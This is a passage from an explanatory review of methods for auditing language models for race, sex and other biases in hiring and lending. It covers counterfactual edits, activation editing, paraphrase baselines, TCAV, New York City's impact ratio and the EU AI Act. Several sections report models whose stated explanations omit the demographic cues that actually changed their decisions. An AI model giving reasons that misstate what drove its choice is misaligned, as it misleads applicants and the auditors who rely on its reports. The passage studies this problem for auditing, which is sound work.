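1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into categories such as "behaviour" and "identity".
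2. It rewrites the question to change one concept, either by removing it or by swapping it between the two people, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers calculate how much each edit changed the distribution of answers.
5. They count how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the edit, then

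effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified nurse, and it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and personality but never sex. The measured effect of the swap is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26), or about 0.42. This measure is zero if the answers don't change and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show which sex benefited.

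Such estimates are noisy with only 50 answers per version, so Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. They then measured faithfulness, the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

On 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about social stereotypes, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, since the 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

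One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to say who was "generally incompetent" and could answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
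| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Each man's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

Much of GPT-4o's 0.64 may reflect caution rather than strong prejudice about wealth. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often named the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had apparently made them decline to choose, although their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question.

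GPT-3.5 also showed a bias, but it was the opposite of the usual stereotype: the model was more than twice as likely to name the man asking for help when he was rich. Yet GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score of the three models on this question, 0.72, because its explanations were accurate about the other two concepts. An auditor should therefore look at the protected attribute separately instead of relying on the overall score.

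### Hiring with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used both families of method on the same hiring decisions. They gave language models real CVs from information technology, changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

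When the prompt gave little other information, four open models had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No". Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

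Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Part of the increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting, which left little room for one group to do better, but only 40% in the realistic one. If a name shifted the logit by the same amount in both settings, a gap of 11 points at 40% acceptance would correspond to roughly 5 points at 87%. The measured gap was only 2 points, so stricter selection probably explains some but not all of the increase.

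The models' reasoning did not reveal this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but it never mentioned race or sex as a reason. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

### Editing race and sex in the activations

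Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. They found a direction for race and another for sex at each layer, using short decision scenarios that a language model had written. Much as in FastCAV, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They then divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a length of 1. For an activation vector v and a direction u, the edit is

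v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If men average 3 and women average 1, the midpoint is 2. A token at 2.7 moves back by 0.7 and one at 1.4 moves forward by 0.6, so both end up at 2. Nothing at right angles to u changes. The researchers did this for every token in every layer. Setting the position to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

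The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked when the CVs carried no names and suggested race only through membership of the alumni group of a college such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. This is surprising because the concepts in Schröder and colleagues' study transferred so badly. One possible reason is that recognising a group in any text is harder than removing what a model uses in one kind of decision.

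The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Candidates accepted before the edit | Candidates accepted after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add about half the racial gap plus half the gap between the sexes, which is at most about 12 points if neither gap was above 12. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

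### Why a changed decision is better evidence

A TCAV score ignores the size of an effect, whereas Karvonen and Marks made a full-sized change by removing the directions, then counted the resulting decisions. The gaps should have remained if the directions had nothing to do with them, so the result is good evidence that the models were using something along those directions.

It is less clear what that something is, because a direction for race may also encode social class or region, which names and colleges suggest too, and the edit would remove those as well. Removing random directions of the same size would be a useful comparison, because a large enough disturbance might shrink the gaps by itself.

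The experiment also could not test equal opportunity, because nobody knew which candidates deserved an interview. Each CV appeared under every kind of name, so qualifications were identical across groups. Real applicants differ, and a rule that penalises career breaks could still disadvantage women after the edit.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) subtracted the average activations for sentences by novices from those for sentences by experts. They used the resulting direction to measure how strongly a model represents a person as an expert. Shifting the activations along this direction, rather than removing it, changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2 2B accepted 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% after a step towards "expert" and 24.8% after a step away. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were 95.3%, 98.9% and 41.2%.

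They also found that stating a user's race, sex or income could shift the model's position along the direction, even when the reading level of its answers stayed about the same. They see this as a hidden bias that behavioural tests miss. But the evidence for race and sex is weak, because the caption of their main chart reports no significant differences for either. The steps that changed hiring decisions may also have been much larger than the shifts caused by a demographic label. A better test would remove only the shift that the label causes and see whether any decisions change.

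### Would any rewording have the same effect?

Language models are sensitive to wording, so an answer may change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the edited concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%.

They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the five concerned sex. They also re-examined a set of 70 decisions about matters such as loans. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, describing the person as Black had changed the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons showed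 an effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing. These samples were small, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, so the results don't show that the models are unbiased.

The share of answers that change is also a poor measure of discrimination. Suppose changing the name on 100 CVs turns 14 rejections into acceptances, while paraphrasing turns seven rejections into acceptances and seven acceptances into rejections. Both change 14 decisions, but only the name change favours anyone. Karvonen and Marks compared acceptance rates, so random changes in both directions would mostly cancel out. Matton and colleagues' measure of effect doesn't show direction, and even a harmless rewording would usually give a value above zero. The many values of 0.03 in the bake-sale table may be little more than noise.

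Yang and colleagues did find a bias when they measured its direction. They asked two Qwen3 models whether a biography belonged to a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, so the rewriting rarely changed the models' answers.

Anyone who rewrites a text to change one concept also has to decide what else should change with it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate CVs from an explicit causal model, so changing one concept also changes everything that depends on it in that model. This gives them reference effects for checking explanation methods. The best methods matched each text with a similar one in which the concept was different, but even these left much room for improvement. GPT-4o responded very little to demographic concepts.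 The reference effects are only as realistic as the causal model behind them. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its results depend on the causal assumptions of the model that rewrites the text.

### Whom do the models favour?

Later audits have mostly confirmed the direction of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for concepts. One language model reads 30 of the cases and proposes concepts that might matter, and another writes versions of each case with more or less of a given concept. The program reports a concept if the concept consistently shifts the tested model's decisions in one direction and the model rarely cites it as a reason.

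In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without stating this in their output, and five favoured candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. The effects were about 3 to 5 points. The program also found preferences that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, the program found 34 of 40. However, it can find only preferences that the first model proposes, and a preference it finds may be legitimate.

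Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases than most of the other models, partly because its reasoning often mentioned race and sex. Mentioning these attributes makes a bias easier to notice but doesn't remove it.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the source of these preferences. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using CVs that stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. After post-training, the stage that teaches models to follow instructions and social norms, the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In a choice between a woman and an otherwise identical man, the woman would be selected about 53 times out of 100.

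A comparison of ten models with their earlier versions found that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the initial effects were small. The chance of choosing the woman rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%, and the chance of choosing the disabled candidate fell from about 49.1% to 47.8%. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, so the disability penalty became smaller relative to qualifications.

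Wang and colleagues also traced the effect inside Olmo-3 32B. They changed one label on a CV, recorded how the activations changed at each layer, and measured how far the change pointed towards choosing that candidate. In the final layer, post-training had shifted the effect of labelling a candidate as a woman or Black in the candidate's favour, and the effect of labelling them as disabled slightly against them. This method doesn't need a vector for "disabled", so it avoids the problem of entangled concepts, but it still depends on what the model associates with the label.

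The direction of the bias can also reverse. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with differently worded job advertisements. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-white candidates. Karvonen and Marks did not use detailed job descriptions, so their tests could have missed this effect. The newest models in these hiring studies date from 2025, and an employer using a later model would need to repeat the tests with its own advertisements.

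## What can an auditor use these tools for?

Karvonen and Marks could edit the activations of Mistral and Gemma because anyone can download those models. They could only submit CVs to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and compare the answers. Most outside auditors can do no more than that. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) observe in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* that such auditors rarely see a model's parameters, training data or the company's internal documents.

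### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Can an outside auditor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Examples with and without the concept, and inputs from the class | Only if the model is open or the company cooperates |
| What-If Tool | Predictions for cases the auditor submits | A set of realistic cases | Yes, if the company allows enough queries |
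| Demographic parity | None, if there is a record of decisions | Decisions and each person's group | Yes, if someone has recorded the groups |
| Equal opportunity | None, if there is a record of decisions | Decisions, groups, and who merited the favourable decision | Often not, because merit is hard to establish |

TCAV requires the most access to the model, so the company's own developers are best placed to use it. It also requires the least information about real applicants, because an auditor can use photographs of women from a search engine without learning any applicant's sex.

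An auditor who can only submit cases has to submit them to the system the company actually uses, including the company's prompt if the system is a language model. Karvonen and Marks found a much larger racial gap in one model when the prompt described the employer, so an audit with a simpler prompt could have missed most of that gap.

Companies often lack the data that group measures require. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders assume in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that records from a system in use will normally contain neither people's protected attributes nor the correct outcomes. Correct outcomes are especially hard to obtain in hiring, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

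### Auditing with a limited number of queries

If each query costs money or the company limits their number, the auditor needs to know when to stop. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. A regulator sets a tolerance δ, such as 10 percentage points, and the auditor submits cases one at a time. After each case, the auditor calculates

Λ = ln(L₁ / L₀)

L₁ is the probability of the results so far under the best-fitting pair of approval rates that differ by more than δ. L₀ is that probability under the best-fitting pair that differ by δ or less. The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises above an upper limit and compliance if it falls below a lower one. If the auditor runs out of queries before either happens, the audit is inconclusive.

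Suppose δ is 10 points and the model has approved 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. The observed gap is 20 points, but Λ is only 0.51, so the results are only 1.7 times as likely under a violation as under compliance. With the same 20-point gap among 500 men and 500 women, Λ is 5.1 and the ratio is about 160. If the gap is 12 points, with 280 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women approved, the ratio is only 1.2 even with 1,000 cases.

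Pitsiorlas and colleagues also found, in experiments on benchmark data, that audits of models close to the tolerance were often inconclusive within a realistic number of queries. Testing equal opportunity took more data than testing demographic parity because it uses only data on people who merit the favourable decision.

They also checked whether seeing a model's scores or logits helps. For demographic parity, this sometimes reduced the number of queries substantially, but for equal opportunity the benefit was unreliable. Scores also change what the auditor is measuring. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, yet a threshold of 0.5 approves all the men and none of the women. Seeing the logits doesn't make TCAV possible, because it also needs activations and gradients.

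### When group labels are missing

Missing labels can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a company selects 50% of its white applicants and 30 of its 100 Black applicants. All the white applicants and all 30 successful Black applicants have recorded their ethnicity, but only 30 of the 70 rejected Black applicants have. An auditor using these records would count 30 of 60 Black applicants selected, or 50%, the same rate as for white applicants.

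Many audits compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing demographic labels change that recommendation. Using US census surveys and five candidate methods, Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the labels for race and sex. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

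Tomar hid labels only while training and adjusting the models, and kept the full set for measuring the gaps and choosing a method, so the results don't show that auditors can manage without labels. The reruns drew different samples of people, while the runs with hidden labels did not, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The more useful finding is how unstable the recommendations were even with no labels hidden. An auditor who reports that missing data changed a conclusion should also report how often an ordinary rerun changes it.

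Tomar's results are also relevant to the What-If Tool's group thresholds. One of the five methods gave each group its own threshold to equalise both kinds of error rate. It narrowed the gap between groups but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. An auditor who reported only the gap would have presented this as an improvement.

### Can a concept score verify compliance?

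Some official guidance is optimistic about TCAV. The Alan Turing Institute's *Concept Activation Vectors*, a page in a guide to techniques for checking AI systems, suggests testing whether concepts such as "gender-associated names" or "employment gaps" influence a hiring algorithm, "enabling systematic bias detection and compliance verification". It also presents TCAV as a way to find out how much youth affects a model's hiring decisions.

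An auditor can't answer that question with TCAV, because the score doesn't reflect the size of an effect. The institute lists several real limitations, including the difficulty of finding good examples and the differences between layers, but it omits this one and the fact that the score doesn't compare how groups fare.

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues are much more sceptical in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023). They reviewed 175 articles from a September 2022 search and sorted the articles' claims about explanations and fairness into seven types.

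| Claimed benefit of explanations | What the survey concluded |
|---|---|
| They make AI fairer in general | Too vague, and easy to find counterexamples |
| They show whether a model meets a fairness measure | Unreliable, because a model can ignore an attribute and still fail |
| They identify the source of unfairness | Depends on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated |
| They help to reduce unfairness | Can also make it worse |
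| They help people judge fairness | Some evidence that certain explanations do, depending on the context |
| They make people see a system as fair | Some evidence, mainly that people feel better informed |
| They help people apply their own idea of fairness | Little evidence of a practical benefit |

The evidence is therefore strongest for the benefits that depend on people's reactions, but those benefits are of little use to an auditor. Making people see a system as fair can even be harmful. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people trust a system more and see it as fairer, although the researchers had presented it as unfair.

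The institute's claim about hiring is mostly of the second type in the table, and the objection is strong here. The imaginary lender that penalises part-time work gives no weight to sex, yet approves men at a far higher rate than women. Conversely, if women qualify at a lower rate than men under a lender's usual rule, the lender may have to take sex into account to approve both at the same rate. How heavily a model relies on an attribute therefore doesn't determine whether it satisfies demographic parity.

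Deck and colleagues were mainly thinking of methods that score the importance of each input feature, so their criticism only partly applies to concept-based methods. A "female" vector can also encode part-time work. When it does, the score may reflect a disparity that the importance of sex would miss. But an auditor can't rely on this, because in the doctor and nurse classifiers, the size of the score difference was a poor guide to the gap in accuracy.

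*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* takes the stronger position that no explanation method applied after training can certify that a model judges every group by the same criteria. This seems right, since an auditor can never try every case or rule out every proxy. It is much easier to show that a model fails. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex reliably reverses a decision, the auditor has proved that the model uses recorded sex.

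Concept scores are easier to defend as a way to choose what to test next. Suppose "employment gaps" has a TCAV score close to 0 for the class "hire", which suggests that gaps count against applicants. An auditor could then remove the gaps from some CVs, rerun the model and count how many decisions change. With text, though, the auditor could have made those edits without computing a score. TCAV is more useful for photographs or video interviews, which are difficult to edit, but it still only helps with concepts that someone has thought to test.

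Deck and colleagues also warn that people can manipulate explanations, which is a good reason not to accept a company's own explanation as proof that its model is fair.

### New York City's impact ratio

Whether a score can verify compliance also depends on what the rules require. The bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools comes from its Local Law 144. An independent auditor must carry it out, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules define the main figure:

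impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 90% of men and 50% of women, the ratio for women is 0.56. For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Publishing a low ratio doesn't by itself break the law, which sets no minimum.

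A concept score can't replace any of these figures because it contains no selection rates. The What-If Tool's group comparisons can supply them if the loaded cases are real applicants whose groups are recorded. Flipping an attribute doesn't provide these figures, because it shows how the model treats edited copies of the same people, not how often it selects actual women and men.

The impact ratio can miss serious unfairness. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe a company with such a bad reputation for hiring women that only strong female candidates apply, while its managers select men and women at equal rates. Suppose the company selects 50 of 100 men and 10 of 20 women, and 18 of the women are qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but the company has selected at most 56% of the qualified women and may have selected every qualified man.

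Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose also comparing applicants and training data with the wider population, which would at least reveal how few women had applied. The example is sound, although two of the three researchers work for a firm that carries out such audits and so have an interest in broader requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring system on the market before December 2027 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

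The table covers the provisions most relevant to bias and explanation. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, and a deployer is the one that uses it.

| Provision | What it requires | Would a concept score satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers must examine their data sets for biases that could lead to discrimination, and deal with them | No, because it describes a trained model and not the data |
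| Article 13 | Providers must make a system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output | Not alone, though it could be part of the documentation |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Not alone, because overseers also need to know its limits |
| Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects | No, because it summarises many cases and not one person's |

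These answers involve some interpretation, because the Act doesn't name any explanation method. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) analysed the Act's requirements for a system that helps hospitals manage intensive-care beds. They think explanations can contribute to transparency and human oversight but can't meet all the obligations alone.

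Technical standards could eventually settle some of this, since the Act presumes that systems that follow them comply with it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The date for Article 86 is less clear than the others. The amendment left most other dates unchanged, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, so the right to an explanation should apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply to hiring until December 2027, so a rejected applicant may not be able to use it before then.

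The amendment also deals with the shortage of group labels. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not let other parties access it. The access restriction protects applicants, but it could prevent an outside auditor from calculating selection rates by ethnicity directly. The auditor might have to give the company code to run and check the totals the company returns.

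Public authorities can get more access to AI systems than private auditors can. The EU's AI Office may order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and may appoint outside experts to help. Its powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would usually oversee a hiring tool that one company builds on another's model. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain information and documents through those authorities. Documents may be enough to check an impact ratio, but calculating a concept score requires access to the model.
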